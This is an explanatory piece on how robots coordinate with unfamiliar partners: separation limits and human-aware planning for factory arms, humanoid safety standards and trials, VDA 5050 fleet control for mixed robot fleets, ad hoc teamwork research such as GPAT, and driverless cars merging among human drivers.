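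Power and force limiting makes a closer handover possible. The designer has to show that contact stays below force and pressure limits, which differ between parts of the body. IBF Solutions distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a hand or another body part against something, from other kinds of contact. The limits for clamping are stricter than those for a brief knock from which the person can recoil. An arm that stays within the limits can work without a fence, but it often has to move slowly, and a sharp-edged bracket in the gripper may make even slow contact unacceptable.

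These rules protect a stranger and a colleague of ten years equally because they use a pessimistic assumption about anyone who might be there instead of a partner model. A few differences between workers still matter. A gripper that passes a tall worker at chest height may pass a shorter one at face height, where a much smaller force can do harm. Whoever assesses the station has to allow for both, even if only one is on the rota.

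### An arm that keeps stopping

If the arm's shortest route to the bolt tray passes one metre from the worker, the arm can't travel it at 1.0 metre per second, because that speed requires a gap of 1.3 metres. It must slow to about 0.72 metres per second or stop. If the worker leans in until the gap is half a metre, the limit drops to about 0.18 metres per second, and below 0.36 metres the arm must stand still. If the worker leans in for a screw three times a minute, for four seconds each time, the arm could lose a fifth of its working time.

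Better cameras would help a little by reducing the allowances for measurement error. But even an arm that measures the worker's position perfectly will keep stopping if it can't predict when the worker is about to reach for a screw. The arm sets off along the shortest route, the worker leans in, and the safety system correctly stops the arm. Nobody gets hurt, but the arm can't continue until the worker moves back, and the worker is waiting for the arm to move out of the way.

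A robot can use its prediction of the worker's movements to choose a better plan. If it expects the worker to reach left in two seconds, it can pass its arm on the right or fetch the other bolt first. It cannot safely use the prediction to shrink the separation distance, because a wrong guess could then cause an injury. A separate safety system still measures the gap and stops the arm if the prediction was wrong, so a newcomer who does something unexpected loses time but stays safe.

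Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this kind of planning with people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The participants did a shared task with a robot that planned its movements around them and with one that always took the shortest path. They finished 5.57% faster with the robot that planned around them, and the time both partners spent moving at once rose by 19.9%. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3%, but the participants' fell by only 2.96%.

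The average gap between person and robot also grew, by 15.1%, and participants said they felt safer and more comfortable. A robot that takes detours and keeps its distance need not be slower, because its speed limit rises with its distance from the person. In the example station, widening a gap of 0.80 metres by 15% raises the arm's speed limit from about 0.52 to 0.64 metres per second, which can more than make up for the extra time a slightly longer route takes.

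A saving of 5.57% is modest, although it would come to almost 27 minutes over an eight-hour shift. The experiment also concerned only the robot's path for avoiding the worker, so it did not test whether the robot could choose the right part to bring.

### Swapping jobs

Nikolaidis and Shah tried to teach a robot what its partner wanted done, and when. They used cross-training, a method from human teams in which people learn a shared task by doing each other's jobs. In their experiment, a person placed screws in three positions and an industrial robot drilled them. Even in this small task, some people liked to place all three screws before any drilling began, while others wanted each screw drilled before they placed the next.

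The researchers described the task as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one step at a time. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the person's next move will lead to screw arrangement s′ if the robot takes action a in arrangement s. These probabilities are the robot's partner model. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in arrangement s. A program calculates the robot's policy from T and R.

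Training took place in a simulator and alternated between two phases. In the first, the person placed screws and the robot drilled. The program updated T by counting the person's actions, which taught the robot what to expect from its partner. In the second, they swapped roles, and each time the person chose a drilling action, the program added a fixed amount to that action's reward. This taught the robot what its partner expected from it.

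How fast T changes depends on how much the designer trusts the starting estimate. Suppose the robot starts with data from the previous worker, who placed the next screw during drilling 80% of the time, and the designer treats that rate as if it came from ten observations. If a newcomer does something else three times, the estimate falls to 8/13, or 62%. Had the designer treated the rate as coming from a hundred observations, the estimate would fall only to 78%. A robot with a lot of data on one worker can therefore be slower to adapt to another, unless someone tells it that the shift has changed.

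Thirty-six people recruited from MIT took part. They first described how they liked to do the task, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a different method. One condition used cross-training. In the other, the person always placed screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, a common way to train a robot by reinforcement learning. Afterwards, everyone did the task with the real robot, wearing a glove that let cameras track their hand.

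After cross-training, 96% of the drilling actions that participants chose for the robot matched its policy, compared with 75% in the other group. Agreement with the statement "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (Abbie was the robot) averaged 3.84 out of 5, against 2.82. The researchers also compared how smoothly the teams worked, using only the 20 participants who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled the last:

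| Average time in seconds | Cross-training | Rating the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot both moving | 5.44 | 3.18 |
| Person idle | 7.19 | 10.17 |
| Robot idle | 4.61 | 9.22 |

Participants' idle time fell by 29%. The paper reports 41%, apparently because it divides the difference by the smaller idle time. Some idle participants were waiting to see what the robot would do next. Others had a robot that had learned the wrong preference, and a few people in the ratings group stood back whenever the robot moved.

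It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from swapping roles. The cross-trained robot received demonstrations of its own job, which contain more information than a rating, and the two groups' robots also used different learning algorithms. Comparing it with a robot that only watched someone do the drilling would have helped separate these effects.

Every robot in the experiment had also practised with the person it was tested with. Cross-training therefore helps a robot and a worker become familiar with each other, rather than preparing the robot to work with a stranger, and a factory would have to repeat it for each new worker. A few rounds in a simulator may be worth the time for someone who will be at the station for months, but they're less attractive for an agency worker covering one shift.

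The researchers calculated the entropy of the robot's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they were about what the person would do. Entropy is zero when a prediction is certain, about half a bit for a nine-to-one guess and one bit for a fifty-fifty guess. By the end of cross-training, the entropy for participants who had changed their minds about how to do the task differed clearly from that for participants who had not. Nikolaidis and Shah suggest that entropy could reveal a mistake or a change in the operator's behaviour. It might also reveal that a different worker has taken over at a change of shift.

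### Robots that learn from demonstrations

More recent robots can learn the whole job from recordings, without a separate program to model the worker. For *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, such as helping to build a small chair. In each demonstration, one person sat at the bench and another steered the robot arm by remote control. The team used these recordings to train vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

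In the chair task, the arm has to work out from the images whether the person is starting with the seat or the back, and hand over the right bolts and screwdriver. The arm had plenty of data on the task, but the person at the bench in the tests had not appeared in the training recordings. A factory robot is in roughly the same position on the first day of a new shift.

The better model, π0.5, had already trained on many other robot tasks. It finished all ten chairs, averaging 121 seconds each. A second model without that background finished five. It failed whenever the person chose one of the two assembly orders, even though its training data included both equally. It also had trouble picking up the tools and bolts, so not all of its mistakes were failures of coordination.

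Even the better model sometimes held out a part before the person was ready for it. Xu and colleagues traced this to the way such models plan. The model plans 16 movements at a time, covering 1.6 seconds, and the arm carries out the first eight before the model plans again. One second before the seated person in a recording holds out a hand, the picture shows somebody who is still busy, but the 16 movements that follow include the start of the handover. The model therefore learns to sometimes offer a bolt to a person who still looks busy.

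This matters more with a slow partner. Suppose, for illustration, that the arm has a 1% chance of setting off too early each time it plans while waiting. If a worker needs four seconds, the arm plans five times and the risk is about 5%. With a newcomer who needs twenty seconds, it plans 25 times and the risk rises to about 22%. The least experienced workers would then receive the most parts at the wrong moment.

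Planning more often reduces these false starts but doesn't eliminate them, and it can make the arm's movements less smooth. Xu and colleagues instead correct the movements while the arm is running, without retraining the model. They tested this with 16 people, who built a radio with the arm's help, a job that takes over five minutes and includes ten handovers. With the correction, the arm could move for longer between plans, and the teams were faster and had fewer failures than with an uncorrected arm that planned more often.

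People also adapt to the robot. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) followed newcomers through twelve rounds of moving blocks beside a robot arm. They paused a lot in the early rounds, and later moved more while the arm was moving. When the arm exaggerated its path to show where it was going, they paused considerably more if it moved slowly than if it moved fast. The researchers suspect that they stopped work to puzzle out what the arm was doing.

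A robot's path can be safe but still unpleasant for the worker, a distinction that *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) makes for manufacturing. In its study, 111 people rated a robot arm that either sped up or slowed down, at a short or a long distance. The questions covered stress and the effort of watching the robot, neither of which is in the separation formula.

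### What accident records leave out

Failures at a shared station can cause anything from a broken wrist to a few wasted seconds. The robot arm may hit the worker. It may offer a part too early, so that the worker fumbles it, or too late, so that both partners stand idle. Workers may also stop using the arm and fetch parts themselves.

Idle waiting can persist even when the robot's only job is to bring things. Shah and other MIT researchers compared a mobile robot with a human assistant at delivering tools and parts to workers on a car assembly line. With the robot, deliveries took up significantly more time and idle time was significantly higher.

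Very little of this would appear in accident records. In the United States, employers have to report a death, an amputation, the loss of an eye or an admission to hospital. They don't have to report a bolt that arrives three seconds early and rolls under the bench, even if it happens forty times a day. They don't have to report that a worker has stopped using the arm either, and this may even reduce the number of recorded injuries, because the robot can't hurt people who stay away from it. In the cooking game, participants likewise learned to keep out of a self-play agent's way, and the score went up.

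The records are more useful for collisions, since they show how badly people are hurt and often what they were doing at the time, but they seldom show why the arm was moving. As with the car that drives past an officer's raised palm, investigators usually need the machine's own recordings to tell a failure of sensing from a failure of coordination. If an arm hits a worker after the robot predicts the wrong movement, a safety system has usually failed as well, because the robot is supposed to keep its separation distance whatever the worker does.

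Injury counts also need to be compared with the hours people spend within reach of a moving robot, since a low count could simply mean that those hours are few. A factory that wants to know whether its arms coordinate well with new workers would learn more from its own logs, which can show how often the safety system stops the arm, how long each partner waits, and how many parts the worker takes from the tray without help. Comparing each worker's first day with their thirtieth would show how much of the problem comes from unfamiliarity.

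### When switching off is dangerous

All of these calculations assume that a robot can stop. For an arm bolted to the floor, the last resort is to cut the power and let brakes lock the joints. A humanoid robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its balance, so it may fall over if it loses power.

Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that the US company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. It can repeatedly lift loads of almost 23 kilograms. If it toppled over at full height, it could hit someone well beyond the 1.3 metres that was enough for the arm. Such a machine has to stop in a controlled way, such as by standing still or sitting down, and its motors and computers have to keep working throughout the emergency.

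Existing standards don't cover factory robots that move around and have to keep their balance. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines, and that the one for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include humanoids, four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

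The standard is still a draft. In 2026 it reached the stage where the responsible committee comments on the text, and ISO's member countries still have to vote on it. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. A separate second part is planned on how to install these robots for a particular job. That part may matter more for a shared workspace, as Part 2 of ISO 10218 does, because it contains the rules on collaboration.

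Agility expects to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale by the end of that year. The company is also helping to write the standard, and if both timelines hold, the robot will be on sale several months before the standard comes out.

Digit 5 is supposed to respond to people in stages. If it detects somebody at a distance, it moves aside or waits for them to pass. If they come very close, it can bend its legs and sit down, so it has much less far to fall. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot has detected. This is meant to keep the robot from shutting off abruptly and then needing a restart. It uses lights and sounds to signal what it is about to do, and a separate safety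 controller triggers the protective response if someone gets too close.

The separation formula shows why the early stages matter. If the robot took two seconds to sit down, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover about 3.4 metres before it had finished reacting and sitting. The robot would have to start sitting while the person was still on the far side of the aisle. But a robot that sat down every time somebody crossed an aisle would get very little done, so in a busy warehouse it will need to predict who is approaching it and who is only walking past.

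The headline of Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) repeats the company's central claim. Agility has so far described only a design, and there are no published figures on how often the robot stops or sits idle beside people it has never met. The announced cues could help newcomers predict what the robot will do next, but a user study would be needed to find out whether a warehouse worker understands them on the first morning.

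### Twenty robots without a full fence

On October 13, 2026, South Korea's industry ministry exempted a trial of 20 two-legged robots from the rule that fences or other barriers must separate industrial robots from workers, Capital's *Coreea de Sud dă undă verde roboților umanoizi în fabrici* reports. The rule is based on the assumption that a robot stays in one place. An analyst quoted in Newspim's *규제 문턱 낮추고 예산 늘리고* (Lee Seok-hoon, 2026) says the rule had made it impossible to deploy humanoids that move around in the same space as workers.

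The robots come from the Korean company Robros and will work at four firms. At Nepes they will clean components for semiconductor packaging, and at Sungwoo Hitech they will position car-body parts. They will stack scaffolding fixings at the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Samho and handle packaging for refrigerated goods at Delivery Lab. The exemption applies only to this trial and comes with extra safety conditions. According to DonanımHaber's *Güney Kore ilk adımı attı*, the government plans to use the results when it updates its general rules for industrial robots.

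The trial should show how well people and humanoids share a space. It may show less about teamwork, since a robot can clean components or stack fixings without anyone handing it anything. A worker and a robot that merely pass each other in an aisle are not a team by the National Academies' definition. Unplanned moments, such as when an employee walks up to take a part from the pile the robot is stacking, will probably be the most informative.

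In a pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoid robot Figure 02 loaded sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding, with barriers separating it from the workers. Good results from such a pilot can show that a robot grasps parts reliably and places them accurately for months, but they aren't evidence of teamwork, because the robot never has to deal with a new colleague's habits.

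### Keeping people and robots apart

Factories still deal with unfamiliar workers mainly by separating them from the robot. A fence works for people of any height, pace or preferred hand, and requires no data about them. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a moving boundary, which lets the worker approach but often stops the robot when they do. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes two other arrangements as prevalent in industry and uses them as baselines in an assembly study. Both also require very little understanding of the partner. In the first, the robot does its own work alongside the person but cannot recover if the shared job goes wrong. In the second, it yields passively to the person's hand and needs constant guidance.

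Keeping the robot behind a fence is sensible for many jobs. A part can slide through a gap in the fence on a tray, so the robot and the worker don't have to be ready at the same moment. A shared bench has to save enough time to justify the slower speeds, the extra sensors and the stops. Humanoids may not save much time yet. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech acknowledged at the beginning of 2026 that its Walker S2 was only 30% to 50% as productive as a person, DonanımHaber reports.

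The tray doesn't work when the job needs both partners at once, for example when one must hold a panel while the other fastens it. Separation is also awkward when the robot has to go where people are. Velagapudi's examples are a robot that loads a pallet and must pause while somebody replaces the pallet, and a robot that walks down an aisle where others are working. He says a cage isn't practical there. The aisle may also have forklifts and delivery carts, many built by other companies.

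## Robots from different makers in one building

A large plant may buy driverless tugger trains from one maker, pallet trucks from another and, from a third, flat robots that drive under racks. They all use the same aisles, but each maker designed its machines to work with its own fleet, so the other makers' machines are unfamiliar partners for any one robot.

Until recently, each maker also supplied its own control system, so a single system could not direct vehicles from several makers, as the German logistics research institute Fraunhofer IML explains in *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024). mfgrobots quotes the roboticist Brian Gerkey on a hospital in Singapore where robots from different vendors don't share maps or messages, and at best avoid each other as obstacles. Avoiding each other may be enough in a wide corridor.

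### Two robots in a narrow aisle

Suppose an aisle is only wide enough for one robot. Robot A, from one maker, enters from the north, and robot B, from another, enters from the south. When they meet, one has to back out.

Maker A's rule is that the empty robot backs out, so that nobody has to reverse with a pallet. Maker B's rule is that the robot that entered later backs out, because it usually has less far to go. Both rules are sensible. Within one fleet, two robots apply the same rule to the same facts, so one reverses and the other waits. In a mixed pair, where exactly one robot is carrying a load, there are four possibilities:

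| Robot A | What A does | What B does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded, entered first | Waits | Backs out | A gets through |
| Empty, entered second | Backs out | Waits | B gets through |
| Loaded, entered second | Waits | Waits | Standoff |
| Empty, entered first | Backs out | Backs out | Both leave, and may drive straight back in |

If the four cases are equally common, two robots from different fleets coordinate on the first attempt only half the time, although each rule always works within its own fleet.

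In an aisle wide enough for two, robots from different makers can end up on a collision course, like the swerving robots in Treutlein and colleagues' example. If maker A's robots pass by moving to their right and maker B's by moving to their left, a southbound A robot and a northbound B robot will both steer to the west side. Their safety scanners should stop them before they touch, leaving them in another standoff.

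One-way aisles prevent robots from meeting head-on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that one-way aisles reduce conflicts, and that two-way aisles are more flexible but need more sophisticated management. In a one-way aisle, a robot that has to go back ten metres may need to drive all the way round the block.

### One controller for every make

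Industry's solution is to have a central controller decide for the robots. VDA 5050 is a common interface between such a controller and mobile robots of any make. The German car industry's association, the VDA, developed it with the VDMA, which represents machinery makers. The current version, 3.0.0, dates from March 2026 and is the first to cover key features of robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026).

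VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines the messages that robots and the fleet controller exchange. The controller sends each robot an order, which lists the points on its route and the stretches between them. The robot may drive the first part of the route, called the base, straight away. The rest, called the horizon, is only a plan. The robot has to stop at the end of the base unless the controller has extended the base by then.

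The controller extends A's base through the narrow aisle to a point beyond the southern end, and ends B's base at a waiting place beside the entrance. A drives through and reports each point as it passes. Once A reports that it has cleared the aisle, the controller extends B's base and B drives in, so neither robot needs a rule for yielding.

For robots that plan their own paths, the controller can instead declare the aisle a release zone, which a robot must request permission to enter. The controller can grant, queue or reject the request, and a robot that gets no answer in time must stay out.

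In return, each robot reports its state whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The report covers the robot's progress along the route, its load, errors, and whether the controller or a person is in charge. A robot that plans its own path also sends that path, with estimated arrival times for the nearest points. A separate factsheet describes the machine, including which types of zone it can process.

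The standard excludes safety requirements, cybersecurity and the logic of traffic management. Every controller must detect and resolve deadlocks, but its maker decides how. That choice matters because a controller cannot take back a base, the part of a route it has released to a robot. Wireless messages can get lost, so the controller has to assume that the robot has already driven the route. VDA considers the procedure for cancelling an order unreliable for the same reason. A badly designed controller could release the northern half of the aisle to robot A and the southern half to robot B, and the two would meet in the middle while following valid orders.

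Conflict-based search is one way to avoid this. The planner first finds the best route for each robot as if it were alone. If two routes clash in the aisle, it makes one plan that keeps A out at that time and another that keeps B out, then continues with the plan that adds less delay. If waiting would delay A by 12 seconds and B by 20, A waits.

*A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Bonetti, Proia and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to vehicles of different sizes in narrow two-way corridors. Such planners plan only a limited time ahead. If that period is too short, the planner could send two vehicles into a long corridor before it detects the clash, so the system extends the period for each vehicle. Throughput was up to 11% higher than with three other systems, one of which used conventional traffic rules.

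### Mixed fleets at work

On April 10, 2024, eight robots from different makers carried goods around a 500-square-metre test field in Dortmund under one controller. VDMA's *Mobile Robots in Production* describes a similar demonstration at a Munich trade fair in June 2025, with robots from seven suppliers on a mock production line.

Some mixed fleets also work every day. At Volkswagen's commercial vehicle plant in Hannover, almost 100 rack-carrying robots come from one supplier and 40 tugger trains from another, according to IoT Use Case's *VDA 5050*. Together they move up to 9,000 racks a day. Many parts have to reach the line in a fixed order, so that a red mirror arrives with a red van, and a standoff in an aisle could delay the whole line. Wildeboer, a German maker of ventilation parts, has six pallet vehicles and one robot for small containers. Kollmorgen, whose software runs on the pallet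 vehicles, says they make more than 83 pallet and cage transports and 22 small-container transports an hour.

Both accounts come from companies that sold part of the system, and neither reports how often robots block each other or how much the plant moved before. They establish that a mixed fleet can supply a working factory, but engineers have to define the routes and enter each vehicle's size and abilities before it can join. KIT's *What is the VDA 5050?*, from the institute that leads the technical work on the standard, likewise says that robots still need onboarding.

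### When the other party isn't connected

Suppose a contractor brings in a cleaning robot with its own software. The robot receives no orders from the controller and sends it no reports, so the controller may treat an aisle as free while the robot is in it. The same can happen with a worker on foot.

If the controller now sends A into that aisle, A has to detect the cleaning robot with its own sensors and stop. An order can allow a robot to leave its line to avoid obstacles, within set limits on either side, but an aisle one robot wide has no room for that. A stays stopped, and B waits outside because the controller has reserved the aisle for A. Somebody has to move the cleaning robot, or the controller has to send A back the way it came.

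The controller can also lose control of a connected robot. A robot that loses its connection continues to the end of its base and stops, so the controller has to keep that stretch clear. If a worker switches a robot to manual control, the robot clears its order but keeps reporting its position, so the controller can route other robots around it.

Many fleets respond to a local problem by stopping every vehicle. Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026), in *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, propose closing off only a small rectangle around the trouble. Robots already inside must stay there, because they may be faulty. Robots far enough away drive counterclockwise round the edge. If that detour would change their arrival time too much, they instead drive up to the rectangle and stop just inside it. The robots going round must all go the same way, but the proof that they won't collide works equally well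 for clockwise. The proof also requires a minimum distance between robots and assumes that the rest of the fleet follows its planned paths, so it doesn't cover a person walking around outside the rectangle.

A person at a screen could steer a stuck robot out of the aisle, but VDA 5050 has no messages for this. In *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, Wagner, Toenning and colleagues designed an extension that adds these messages and tested it in simulation.

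### Working out what a stranger leaves undone

Researchers who study ad hoc teamwork want robots themselves to cope with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of rescue robots from different organisations that have to work together on the spot. The paper's method, GPAT, involves no messages between teammates and no learning during the task.

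GPAT first trains a separate policy with each of several known teams. It then keeps all these policies in use and can switch between them at every step. Earlier methods either choose the stored policy that best suits the new partner or train one policy with a varied population of partners.

For each stored policy i, the robot has an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of the future reward if it takes action a in situation s and then follows that policy with the partner it trained with. It chooses the action with the highest estimate from any policy:

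action = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

If policy 1's estimates are 5 for turning left and 2 for turning right, and policy 2's are 3 for left and 6 for right, the robot turns right because 6 is the highest estimate. It then repeats the comparison in the new situation, where policy 1 may have the highest estimate.

This rule is called generalized policy improvement. It guarantees that a single agent will do at least as well as with any one of the stored policies when its goal changes but its surroundings behave as before. The guarantee no longer holds with a new partner, because the goal stays the same but the surroundings change with the partner's behavior.

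In one of the simulated tasks, two agents collect red, orange and yellow objects, each worth one point to the team. Policy 1 learned to collect red because its training partner took orange and yellow. Policy 2 learned to collect orange because its training partner took red and yellow. The new partner takes only yellow. Once the red objects are gone, the agent should switch to policy 2, but the estimate for policy 1 still includes the orange objects that its old partner would have collected. The agent therefore stays with policy 1 and neglects the orange objects.

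GPAT corrects for this with difference rewards, which count only the agent's own contribution. Each one is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if the agent had acted at random and its partner had done the same as before. If the partner picks up an object, the team gets 1 point whatever the agent does, so the agent's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If the agent picks one up, and only one of its five possible actions would have done so, acting at random would have earned 0.2 points on average, so its difference reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Estimates based on these rewards give policy 1 much less credit for its old partner's work.

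Nigam and colleagues compared GPAT with three other approaches, each with a partner it had not met. The table gives each score as a percentage of what an agent achieved after training with that partner:

| Task | GPAT | Best single stored policy | One policy trained with all known partners | Equal blend of stored policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting, half the stored skills useful | 95.9 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 57.5 |
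| Collecting, all stored skills useful | 94.5 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 67.9 |
| Collecting, no stored skill useful | 69.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 73.3 |
| Catching prey in a team of three | 86.5 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Overcooked with onion and tomato soup | 35.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

GPAT does well when the right behaviour combines things it has already learned. In Overcooked, one policy had learned to add tomatoes and the other to add onions. The new partner preferred to handle the dishes, so the agent had to add both ingredients. It did far better than the alternatives but reached barely a third of the achievable score.

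When the library contained nothing useful, GPAT came last. Difference rewards seem to have made this worse, since GPAT scored higher without them, at 76.7%. In the other two collecting tasks, removing difference rewards lowered the score from 95.9% to 87.4% and from 94.5% to 82.0%. A robot maker would therefore need some idea of what its customers' other robots do to decide what to put in the library.

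The researchers also ran the collecting task on two small wheeled robots in an area 12 feet square, where a motion-capture system tracked their positions. The GPAT robot collected red and orange while its partner collected yellow, as intended. The researchers reported no scores, and the test area had no narrow aisle.

The GPAT agent could get stuck in an aisle because its choice depends only on the current situation, not on how long that situation has lasted. If both robots are standing still, nothing changes, so an agent that chose to wait will probably keep waiting. In *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, Nigam (2026) plans a version that infers how a partner behaves from what it does during the task. That version might treat the other robot's failure to move as evidence about that robot's rule for yielding.

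### Several robots among several strangers

GPAT also assumes that the developer controls just one member of the team. In a building with two fleets, one maker might control eight robots that have to work with five from another maker. Researchers call this N-agent ad hoc teamwork. If a developer controls N of the M robots, N = 1 is the usual ad hoc problem and N = M is ordinary team training without strangers. When N is between these, the developer's robots have to adapt to the strangers and coordinate with one another.

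If each of the eight robots had its own copy of GPAT, all eight could head for the same red object while the strangers collected yellow ones, because no copy had trained with a partner that also collected red objects. The developer could instead train the robots as a group with changing numbers of strangers, so that they learn to divide up the remaining work even when two of them are away charging.

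### Protocol or adaptation

For the narrow aisle, a common interface is the better remedy if every machine uses it. Each robot then receives an instruction and doesn't have to guess which rule the other robot follows. A plant chooses which robots it buys, so it can require the interface.

But the interface is itself a convention that both sides have to use. VDA 5050 is voluntary, and *Why interoperability is critical to the warehouse of the future* introduces a separate standard from MassRobotics, a non-profit innovation centre. Major new versions of VDA 5050 typically break compatibility with older ones, and some robots cannot process zones at all. A new controller may therefore have as much trouble coordinating with an older truck as with the contractor's cleaning robot.

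Learned adaptation makes more sense for these machines, for rescue robots that meet in an emergency, and for people, who don't send state reports. A plant could use both methods. The controller would allocate the aisles among connected robots, and a robot that met a person or an unconnected machine would use a learned policy to propose waiting, backing out or going round. The controller would still have to approve any new route, and the safety system would stop the robot if the policy was wrong.

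A plant manager can also close an aisle to pedestrians or ban a robot that doesn't use the interface, but a driverless car has to share the road with whoever is driving on it.

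## Driverless cars and ordinary drivers

A driverless car joining a busy road can pull into a gap only if the driver behind the gap eases off, and that driver is trying to guess whether the car will go. They may collide if each expects the other to give way, but if both hold back, the gap goes unused and the traffic behind them slows down.

An unprotected left turn, which crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow, poses the same problem. Oncoming drivers have priority, but some slow down to let a waiting car through. If a driver slows for a pothole and the waiting car's software mistakes this for yielding, the car will turn into that driver's path. At a four-way stop, US drivers normally go in order of arrival, and when two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. But drivers don't always agree on who arrived first, and when four arrive together, each has another driver on the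 right, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first.

Traffic law removes some of the guesswork in these situations. Drivers settle the rest by edging forward, hanging back or flashing their lights, and these signals mean different things in different places.

### When it pays to go

Suppose a successful merge is worth +1 to a driverless car, pulling out in front of a driver who doesn't yield costs 20, and waiting for another gap costs 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative. If p is the probability that the other driver yields, going is worth on average:

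p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−20) = 21p − 20

Going beats waiting when 21p − 20 is greater than −0.2, so p has to exceed 19.8/21, or about 94%.

| Drivers who yield | Average value of going | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | +0.37 | −0.20 | Go |
| 94.3% | −0.20 | −0.20 | Equal |
| 90% | −1.10 | −0.20 | Wait |

If a developer tunes the car in a city where 97% of drivers yield, it will go at every gap rather than wait. In a city where 90% yield, the same car loses 1.10 per merge, when waiting would lose only 0.20. It also pulls out in front of an unyielding driver ten times in a hundred instead of three, even though its sensors and steering work as well as before. A car tuned for the second city waits at every gap in the first, and does 0.57 worse per merge than if it had gone. As in the lever game, the best move depends on the partners.

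The car can do better in either city if it can tell which drivers will yield. Suppose that in the 90% city it first edges towards the lane, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. Of the drivers who are going to yield, 95% ease off, and so do 5% of the others. Of the drivers who ease off, 99.4% then yield, well above the threshold. If the car goes only when the driver eases off, it averages about +0.63, far better than always going or always waiting.

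### When every path looks blocked

The traditional way to plan a driverless car's movements is to predict what other drivers will do and then avoid them. The software estimates where each nearby vehicle could be over the next few seconds and discards every path that comes too close to any of those positions. The car then takes the best remaining path, or waits if there is none.

In dense traffic, a driverless car can wait indefinitely for a large enough gap to merge. Suppose vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second with 30 metres between them. If the merging car is 5 metres long and its software requires 15 metres of clear road both in front and behind, it needs a gap of 35 metres, so none of the gaps is long enough. But a driver who slowed by one metre per second for five seconds would open the missing 5 metres.

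Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this difficulty in 2010 for robots in crowds and called it the freezing robot problem. The robot's uncertainty about where each person will be grows until it covers every route. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that predicting people more accurately isn't enough to solve the problem. Even a robot that knew exactly where each person was heading could freeze, or take a needless detour, when a group approached shoulder to shoulder, because it would predict no gap even though the people would have moved apart to let it through. During one run in a cafeteria, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

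Trautman instead has the robot predict everyone's paths together, including its own. The program considers whole combinations of paths and gives little weight to those in which anyone comes too close to anyone else. In the more probable combinations, the people and the robot all step aside a little. The robot then follows its own part of the plan.

He tested this in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, over 488 runs at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A robot that finds no way through may also swerve into an awkward path, so freezing isn't necessarily the safe option.

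A pedestrian can stop within a step or two, and a bump from a slow robot rarely does much harm. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs far more room to stop and has far less margin for error, so its software can't simply assume that people will cooperate. In the merge example, that assumption has to be right at least 94% of the time.

### Planning for the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, treat the other driver's behaviour as something the car can change. They first use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what a human driver is trying to achieve, by finding the reward function R_H that best explains examples of driving.

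The software then considers each plan u_R that the car might follow. For each one, it calculates the response u_H that would score highest under R_H, and works out how well the car would do if the person responded that way:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

chosen plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_R is the car's own reward. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the interaction between the car and human drivers as a leader–follower game, and compares it to the way drivers nudge into a lane so that the cars already there slow down.

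Some of the car's behaviour looked like signalling, though nobody had programmed specific signals into it. It merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, and it backed up slightly at an intersection so that they would go first. It could also block two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. A user study suggested that such manoeuvres influenced real people.

In the merge example, an early and visible move towards the lane may raise p, so p is no longer a fixed fact about the city. But the calculation assumes that the driver has noticed the car and will respond sensibly. A driver looking at a phone may do neither, and a car that has already started to move in is then in more danger than one that waited.

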